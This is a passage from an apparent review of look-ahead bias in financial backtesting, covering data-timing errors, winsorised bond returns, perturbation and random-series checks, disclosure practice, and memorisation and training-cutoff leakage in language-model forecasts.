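Timing errors in option data can be much shorter than a day. *Better Opt Out* (Honarvar and Howard, 2025) examined signals that use option prices to predict share returns, and traced a look-ahead bias to option and share prices being observed at different times. Suppose a dataset records share prices at 4:00 and option prices at 4:02. News at 4:01 affects that day's recorded option price but not the recorded share price until the next day, so the option price appears to predict the next day's share return.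 Delaying the option signal by a day would prevent this.

In corporate bond research, leakage can occur when researchers edit the returns themselves. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti, 2026) examines winsorising, which caps extreme values at a chosen percentile. Many bond studies calculate the cap from the full sample and apply it to returns earned after the strategy has chosen its bonds.

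A momentum strategy buys the bonds with the highest past returns and sells short those with the lowest. Past losers sometimes rebound sharply, which is costly for a short seller. If one rebounds by 80% but the backtest caps returns at 20%, it records a loss of only 20%. Between 2002 and 2024, six-month momentum earned 0.30% a month with the cap and nothing without it. Twelve-month momentum gained 0.26% a month with the cap but lost 0.13% without it.

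A backtest's conclusion can depend on whether the researcher edits extreme gains or extreme losses. Dropping bond returns above 10% a month gave six-month momentum an alpha (a return that exposure to the bond market does not explain) of about 0.60% a month. Dropping returns below −10% made the alpha large and negative. Dickerson and colleagues recommend setting thresholds from past data only. An investor could use such thresholds to choose bonds, but could not earn a capped return at any threshold, because the investor would still suffer the full loss. The test should therefore use unedited returns, except where recording errors need correcting.

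Full-sample winsorising and full-sample normalisation both use statistics from the whole dataset. Normalisation did almost no harm in the share panels because it only rescaled the inputs, whereas winsorising changed the profits.

### Revised data and lists of survivors

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) separates the date a piece of data describes from the date it became available. Economic growth for the first quarter describes January to March, but the first estimate comes out later, and the statistics office then revises it several times. Delaying the final figure by a month accounts for the late release but not for the revisions, so a backtest has to use the version that traders had at the time.

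Google search volumes have the same problem. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, point out that an earlier study used these data to simulate trading from 2004, although they were not reliably available before August 2008. The earlier study also took its search terms from editions of the *Financial Times* published up to 2011, so it chose them using information from the future.

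Lists of shares can leak in a similar way. If a researcher tests a strategy on today's index members, the backtest omits companies that have since failed or shrunk. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) found performance differences of up to 8% between portfolios with and without this bias, over periods between 1926 and 2007. The panels of Zhang and colleagues may have it too. The American panel has 422 to 439 shares on every day from 2010 to 2024, which is very stable for an index whose membership keeps changing, and the benchmark does not fully reconstruct past membership. The bias would affect the clean Sharpe ratios more than the comparisons between runs, since every run uses the same shares.

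### Altering the data after the decision

The most direct check for look-ahead bias is to change the future and see whether the forecast changes. Fonseca gives the exact condition. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that agree on everything available by time t. The backtest is free of look-ahead bias if

decisionₜ(D) = decisionₜ(D′)

for every such pair and every t. The idea comes from computer security, where a program's public output must not depend on its secret inputs. In a backtest, the future takes the place of the secret.

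To apply the check:

1. Choose a decision time, run the whole procedure from the raw data, and save the forecasts and positions.
2. Alter everything that became available later, including prices, volumes, company accounts and the list of shares.
3. Run the whole procedure again with the same random seeds, including the scaling, tuning and fitting.
4. Compare the forecasts and positions for that decision. Any difference is evidence of a leak.
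5. Repeat with other dates and other alterations.

Refitting the model in the third step also exposes a random split. If the model was trained on later rows, altering them will usually change the forecast. Reusing the fitted model would miss this leak.

Zhang and colleagues tried the check on ridge regression in 2024. Altering later data left the clean forecasts unchanged, but moved the forecasts with centred features by a normalised 3.06 in the American panel and 2.41 in the Chinese one. Altering only data from after the close would not detect the same-day open error, because the features involved use data only up to the close. The cutoff has to be the moment of the trade. They therefore ran a second check that replaced each day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open. In the American panel, the leaky version's Sharpe ratio fell by 35.35, while the clean version's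 changed only slightly.

A forecast that stays the same is weaker evidence than one that changes. Fonseca ran a version of this check on 33 leaky procedures, and it missed 18 of them. A simpler check, which compares outputs after shifting the data window, missed all 33. Fonseca designed the cases to be hard to detect, so these are not failure rates for ordinary research, but they illustrate three weaknesses:

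- **The leak affects dates that nobody tested.** If a leak affects 1% of dates, a check on 100 random dates misses it 37% of the time, and a check on 300 misses it 5% of the time. It makes sense to include dates around refits, month ends and data releases.
- **The alteration is too small to change a decision.** A rule that buys whenever tomorrow's price is above 50 gives the same answer for 60 and 70. Comparing raw scores instead of buy and sell decisions helps, as do several different alterations.
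- **The data carry the wrong date.** If a file lists a revised earnings figure under its original date, the check treats it as past data and leaves it alone.

The check also misses a list of survivors read from a fixed file, and the capped bond returns. Capping changes the profit recorded after the decision, but not the forecast or the positions. The researcher can find this error by recalculating the profits from the positions and the unedited prices.

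Fonseca's own solution analyses when each input becomes available, without running the backtest. It caught all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of 20 clean procedures, because it cannot detect when a calculation ignores or cancels out a future value. It also relies on correct dates.

### Replacing the inputs with random series

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed suggest replacing first the price returns and then the external data with random series. If the backtest still makes money, there is a bug somewhere. Nikolopoulos's audit, which uses simulated markets, is a more elaborate version of this check.

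The two replacements find different errors. With random returns, the researcher rebuilds every price-based feature from the simulated prices. Nothing is then predictable, so features computed over centred windows, or purchases at a price from before the signal, will produce profits that should not exist. With random external data and real prices, a remaining profit cannot come from the external data. It may come from a bug, but a strategy that mostly holds shares also earns money in a rising market, so the researcher should subtract what holding the shares throughout would have earned.

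The researcher should run the backtest on many random series, because one is not enough to detect a leak. With a 5% significance test, about 10 of 200 simulations should look significant by chance, and more than about 16 would be suspicious. These simulations should exclude trading costs, which can hide a small leak.

A test on random series cannot detect errors in the data they replace. Random search volumes contain no revisions, and simulated shares never go bankrupt unless the researcher programs them to. The test would probably also miss the error of capping bond returns. If all simulated bonds have the same distribution of returns, a cap affects the long and short sides equally, whereas in real data it affects past losers more because they had the sharpest rebounds.

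A random input can also serve as a control for the researcher's choices. The Google study's best search term, "debt", had a t-statistic of 2.3. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed applied a similar strategy to the names of 200 medical conditions, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, and the best, the game "Moon Patrol", had a t-statistic of 2.7. Judged by these statistics, "debt" was no more credible than "Moon Patrol", although a finance term is easier to explain.

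### Comparing splits and baselines

Scoring the same model under a random and a chronological split shows how much it gains from training on the test period. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on large language models, treats a sharp fall under the time-ordered test as a sign of substantial look-ahead contamination. The comparison is fairest when both versions use the same test days and the same amount of training data:

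1. Choose a recent period and set aside a random half of its days as the test set.
2. Train one model only on data from before the period.
3. Train a second model on the same number of rows, including the other half of the period.
4. Score both on the test days.

A large gap between a model's random-split and chronological-split scores means the random-split score is unreliable. Centred features, revised data and capped returns inflate both scores, so the backtest may still have look-ahead bias even if the gap is small.

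Comparing the model with a trivial baseline catches a different mistake, crediting the model with results that needed no model. If shares rose in 70% of the six-month periods in the test, a model with 68% accuracy does worse than always predicting a rise. Useful baselines include repeating the last value, holding the index and holding every share in the dataset in equal amounts. The last has the same survivorship bias as the strategy, so comparing the two removes some of that bias.

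Beating a baseline does not rule out a leak, because a leak can easily produce that result. A baseline with no fitted parameters can still help locate the error. The momentum rule had none, so when its Sharpe ratio jumped to 5.90, overfitting could not have been the reason. That left the timing of the data and the trade as possible causes.

### What a paper should disclose

No check can replace a description of how the data were selected and split. A reader can't tell from "We used 80% of the data for training" whether the test days came later. Duarte and colleagues had to try 190 procedures to work out how one of the option papers had selected its sample. Fonseca cites a review of trading agents built on language models in which only a small minority of studies documented a time-consistent split.

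The items below would let a reader judge the split and repeat the test. The examples describe an imaginary study.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of split and exact dates | Chronological, by date: training 2010–2018, validation 2019–2020, test 2021–2025 |
| Refitting | Settings fixed after 2020; monthly refits on all earlier data |
| Label horizon and gap | 20-day returns; no training label extends past the refit date |
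| Timing of inputs and trades | Inputs available by the close; purchase at the next day's open |
| Versions of the data | Company accounts as first published, dated by publication |
| Choice of assets | Index members on each date, including companies that later failed |
| Filters and caps | Minimum price on the previous day; no caps on test returns |
| Extent of the search | 40 settings compared on the validation data; one final score on the test data |
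| Baselines | All shares in equal amounts, over the same dates and with the same costs |
| Leakage checks | Future data altered at 300 decision dates, with a full refit each time |

Zhang and colleagues go further and release files listing the exact dates of every split and the time each feature became available, so other researchers can check the timing without guessing at the code. A study that uses a pretrained model should also state when that model's training data end.

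## Does a chronological split work for models pretrained on later data?

A pretrained model learns from a large collection of text or numbers before a researcher applies it to a particular task. The researcher may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Splitting the fine-tuning data by date doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining. If a language model's training text runs to 2025 and the test covers 2018, the model has trained on data from before and after the test period, as in an interpolation-style split.

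The training text may contain the outcome a model is asked to forecast. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the jump, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. In a backtest that gave the model the loan announcement and asked for a forecast, this would look like a correct prediction.

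The survey *Agentic Trading* found that 50 of 80 trading systems report a time-consistent split, a larger share than in the review that Fonseca cites. Such a split controls the dates on which a system trades but not the dates of the text that trained its language model, so a description of the split does not show whether the model was trained on later data.

### When later data make forecasts worse

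Chen and colleagues tested five small time-series models, each with a separate version for every year. The 2009 version, for example, was trained on daily company returns through 2009. The models forecast stock market returns in the United States and 13 other countries over one, three, six and twelve months. The return history given to the model always stops at the forecast date, so only the version changes.

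For a forecast period starting in 2010, the 2009 version is the clean one. Chen and colleagues compared it with the 2010, 2011 and 2012 versions. Among models trained on American returns, the later versions had larger squared errors on the American market in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median increase was 5.94% of the squared error from forecasting the historical average return.

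The reason lies in how a change in a forecast affects its squared error. Let e be the clean forecast's error (the outcome minus the forecast) and D the change when a later version replaces the clean one. The new error is e − D, so the squared error falls by

e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D².

The first term, 2eD, is the alignment gain, which is positive if the forecast moves towards the outcome. The second term, D², is subtracted as a penalty for moving the forecast at all.

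Suppose the clean forecast is 0.5% and the later version forecasts 0.9%, so D is 0.4. If the market returns 1.5% in one month, e is 1 and the net effect is 0.8 − 0.16, or 0.64. If it returns −0.5% in the next, e is −1 and the net effect is −0.8 − 0.16, or −0.96. The 0.8 and −0.8 cancel, leaving an average net effect of −0.16, so the later version is worse on average. The same is true of any revision unrelated to the clean forecast's errors.

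To break even, the revisions need a correlation with the errors of more than half their relative size:

κ > r/2,

where κ is essentially that correlation and r is the typical revision divided by the typical error. In the American tests r averaged 0.27, so κ had to exceed about 0.14. It averaged −0.01. The later versions changed the forecasts considerably, but not towards the outcomes.

These models probably had little opportunity to recall specific outcomes, because they were trained on the daily returns of individual companies and tested on the monthly returns of whole markets, with no names or dates in the input. They learned more general patterns from later years, which may have suited earlier markets less well.

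The versions were also trained separately, so some of the change comes from retraining rather than from later data. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues looked at an ordinary update, such as moving from the 2008 version to the 2009 version for a 2010 forecast, which adds only past data. On average, this reduced the American error, measured as a percentage of the benchmark's error, by 0.72 percentage points. Moving from the 2009 version to the 2010 version increased it by 5.65 points.

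The contrast is less certain than it looks, because there are only five models and each model's results are related to one another. After adjusting for this, the difference has a t-statistic of −1.21 in the United States and −1.40 elsewhere, neither of which is significant. The same pattern appears in all 13 other markets, but these are not fully independent tests because the same five models produced every forecast.

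The effect can change sign with different training data. When the models also trained on companies outside the United States, the later versions reduced the error on American companies by a median of 1.37% of the benchmark's error. These models had more room to improve, because the clean versions trained only on American companies were the most accurate in 16 of the 20 combinations.

A backtest with a later version is invalid even if its score is lower, because no trader could have had that model at the time. Here, leakage mostly made the backtests understate what a trader could have achieved. Using the later versions' forecasts to choose how much to invest in the American market reduced the certainty-equivalent return, the risk-free return an investor would value as much as the risky one, by a median of 1.77 percentage points a year. But with only five models and 252 months, none of the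 individual differences was statistically significant.

### The look-ahead premium in headline ratings

*DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for language models. The researchers trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models then rated 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for the share price, coded as 1, 0 and −1.

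In the clean test, the previous year's model rates each headline, so the 2017 model, for example, rates headlines from 2018. In the leaky test, the 2024 model rates every headline. Yan and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other families of dated models, from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025). Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The Sharpe ratios below are for long-short portfolios based on the headline ratings.

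| Model | Clean Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio with 2024 model | t-statistic of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 | 10.65 |
| Kelly and colleagues, base model | 3.37 | 3.52 | 10.98 |
| Kelly and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 | 3.99 |
| He and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 1.22 | 1.51 |

The last column comes from a regression of the next day's return on two parts of the leaky rating:

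r = α + δ + β₁F + β₂(B − F) + ε.

F is the clean rating, B is the 2024 model's rating, and α and δ remove each company's and each day's average return. A positive β₂ means that the difference between the two ratings helps to predict the return. Yan and colleagues call this the look-ahead premium. For their own instruction-tuned models, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference predicted a return that was 0.264 percentage points higher.

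However, a positive β₂ does not require any knowledge of the future. The regression can also be written as

r = α + δ + (β₁ − β₂)F + β₂B + ε,

so β₂ measures whether the second rating is useful once the first is known. Two clean models that make different mistakes would each add something to the other. If they were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, the best forecast would give both ratings the same positive weight. The large t-statistics therefore show that the 2024 model adds information, but not that the information came from the future.

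The direct comparison gives a better estimate of the inflation, and the effect is smaller. The return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating rose from 0.283% to 0.330%, and the Sharpe ratio rose by 14%. Over 11 years, the Sharpe ratio gap of 0.45 is about 1.5 standard errors if the two portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.5, or 2.4 if the correlation is 0.8.

Some of the gain could still come from the 2024 model being better at reading headlines. Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely because every version was trained on a similar amount of text, and because the clean versions from Kelly and colleagues performed steadily after 2014. A stronger control would be to add a second clean model, such as the one from two years before the headline, and estimate its β₂.

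### Are forecasts better where the model has memorised the outcome?

Gao and colleagues used the Kodak question to measure memorisation directly. For each company and date, Llama-3.3-70B had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown" without seeing any news. Their score, L, is the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down", so it is near 1 when the model picks a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown".

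The sample has 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. About 23% had an L of at least 0.95, and about 42% had nearly all the probability on "unknown". In 2024, after the model's training data ends, L never reached 0.0001.

The researchers then asked the model to rate the headlines, and estimated

r = α + λ + φS + ηL + δ(S × L) + u,

where r is the next day's return, S is the rating (1, 0 or −1), and α and λ again remove company and daily averages. If memorisation helps the forecasts, δ should be positive, because the rating will predict returns better where L is high.

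The estimate of δ was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64, and φ was 0.141. A good headline therefore predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher than a neutral one when the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher when it was sure of its recall. Without L in the regression, the difference was 0.21 points. If 0.14 points is the effect without memorisation, memorisation accounts for about a third of the model's apparent forecasting power. Gao and colleagues do not estimate this share, because their test shows only whether memorised outcomes affect the forecasts.

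A positive δ has another possible explanation. L was highest in 2020, when the press covered dramatic price moves heavily. Share prices may also react more strongly to news at such times, which would make the ratings look better even if the model recalled nothing. The company and daily averages don't remove this effect, so the regression would also need to let the rating's effect vary with volatility.

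The recall answers are stronger evidence of look-ahead bias because they predicted returns without any headline (t = 3.53), and only in the half of the sample where L was higher. A similar test on company investment, using earnings call transcripts, also gave a positive but weaker δ (t = 2.01).

In 2024 the interaction was not significant (t = 1.06), as one would expect without memorisation, but this is weak evidence because L barely varied that year and the regression had almost no chance of detecting an interaction. The headline ratings predicted returns more strongly in 2024 than before, at 0.44% compared with 0.21%. One year is a short sample, but this result shows that the model could forecast without recalling the outcome.

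### What newer experiments add

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested whether seeing outcomes in training causes a language model to forecast more accurately. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents about forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The two copies were about equally accurate on questions with no such documents. One document on a question reduced the squared error of the probability forecast by about 0.01, and 64 documents reduced it by 0.063.

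Even a partial memory can help a lot. If it moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome, the squared error falls by a share

1 − (1 − w)².

Suppose that, without the planted documents, a model gave a probability of 0.6 to an event that happened. Moving that forecast halfway to 1 raises it to 0.8 and cuts the squared error from 0.16 to 0.04, a reduction of 75%. The planted documents helped most on the questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. In a market backtest, the largest gains would similarly come from surprises such as Kodak's.

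Using a later model helps with some tasks but not all. In *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, Brini (2026) trained an encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers, for each year from 2010 to 2024, using earnings calls up to that year. When each encoder was built by further training the previous year's, later encoders were better at finding the passages that answered questions about earlier calls. Extra training on text already used did not produce this gain, so the later text was responsible.

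The same later encoders forecast share returns no better than the clean ones, at any horizon from a day to a quarter. Brini also cites two studies that found no evidence that newer language models forecast returns better. In these designs, a separate forecasting model learns from the encoder's numerical output, and nobody asks the language model what happened to a named company. This may leave little opportunity to use a memorised outcome.

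### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Train models only on dated text | Weaker models and expensive training | Undated tuning data or search tools |
| Test only after the training cutoff | A short test period | Later updates, web access or a wrong cutoff date |
| Hide names and dates | Loss of useful context | Events recognisable from other details |
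| Record forecasts live | Years of waiting | Very little, if the forecasts cannot be changed |

Kelly and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a version each year from 2013 to 2024. Their results are more mixed than their claim that this sacrifices "very little" ability. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of language and common sense, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. Gemma-3-1B, about a quarter of the size, scored 58.5%.

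The gap matters less for simple tasks. In the headline test of Yan et al., this family had a clean Sharpe ratio of 3.37, not far below Gemma-3-4B's 3.91, which may include look-ahead bias. The gap would probably hurt performance more on tasks that need long chains of reasoning. He et al. therefore describe the accuracy of their dated models as a conservative lower bound.

Training dated models also takes a lot of computing. Each of the twelve models in *DATEDGPT* took about 2,000 hours on A100 chips, even though the models are very small by current standards. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) lists commercial dated models with more than 500 billion parameters, but a researcher who uses one has to trust the vendor's dates.

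Every other part of the system needs the same cutoff date as the model. Modern language models write much of the data for instruction tuning, and they can introduce facts from after the cutoff. Yan and colleagues limited this risk by restricting each example to words from a dated source document and a list of common connecting words. A search tool that picks documents for a dated model can also leak later information, as Brini showed using encoders. Even if no later information leaks in, the model uses methods that nobody had at the time, so its backtest measures what the information was worth rather than what a trader in, say, 2014 could have done.

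Testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff works with the strongest models and needs no retraining, but Li, Wang and Ma (2026) point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that this period is usually too short for reliable conclusions. Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, can now be tested on almost three years of later data, which gives a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 0.6. For Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, there are about ten months of later data, and the standard error is 1.1. Switching to a newer model restarts the test period at that model's cutoff.

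Both the decision date and the outcome must come after the model's training cutoff. In Gao and colleagues' investment test, the post-cutoff sample includes earnings calls from the third quarter of 2023, matched with company spending in early 2024. The model could not have read about that spending, but its training data included text written in the months after some of the calls.

Zhang and Stadie show why comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is not a reliable way to measure leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after the cutoff, so the models had no outcomes to recall. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, probably because their training data were more up to date for those. A fall in performance after the cutoff can therefore occur without leakage, and a steady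 score does not prove that a backtest is clean.

A researcher can replace "Kodak" with "the company" and remove the date before asking for a forecast. This masking takes little effort and keeps the long test period. But a headline about a company whose shares tripled on a loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients would still identify Kodak. Gao and colleagues cite a study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which masking failed to prevent recall. Masking also removes legitimate knowledge, such as what the company sells and how large it is, so a lower score after masking could reflect either less leakage or less context. Asking the model to name the company and date from the masked text is a useful check.

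Li and colleagues instead try to remove the effect of what the model has memorized. They run the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to elicit memorized information, then reduce the second output's influence on the first. In tests of five models, this cut the average return in the 2010–2020 backtest by up to 67.1%. For the three larger models, it changed the average Sharpe ratio by no more than 0.10 in 2025, which came after their training. These results are encouraging, but a lower return does not show that the method removed the right amount of the memorization effect, and the 2025 test covers only one year.

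Live evaluation means recording each forecast before the outcome is known, so the model cannot have read the answer. Researchers also cannot adjust the prompts or trading rules to fit the results, as they could when testing on past data from after the model's training cutoff. But live evaluation is slow, because an observed Sharpe ratio of 1 takes nearly four years of returns to differ significantly from zero. The developer may replace or withdraw the model long before then.

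Old forecasts made in real time can also help check a backtest. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with real-time forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's advantage in squared error was 0.078 larger for questions resolved just before its December 2025 cutoff than for those resolved just after. This suggests leakage, although one side of the comparison had only 60 questions.
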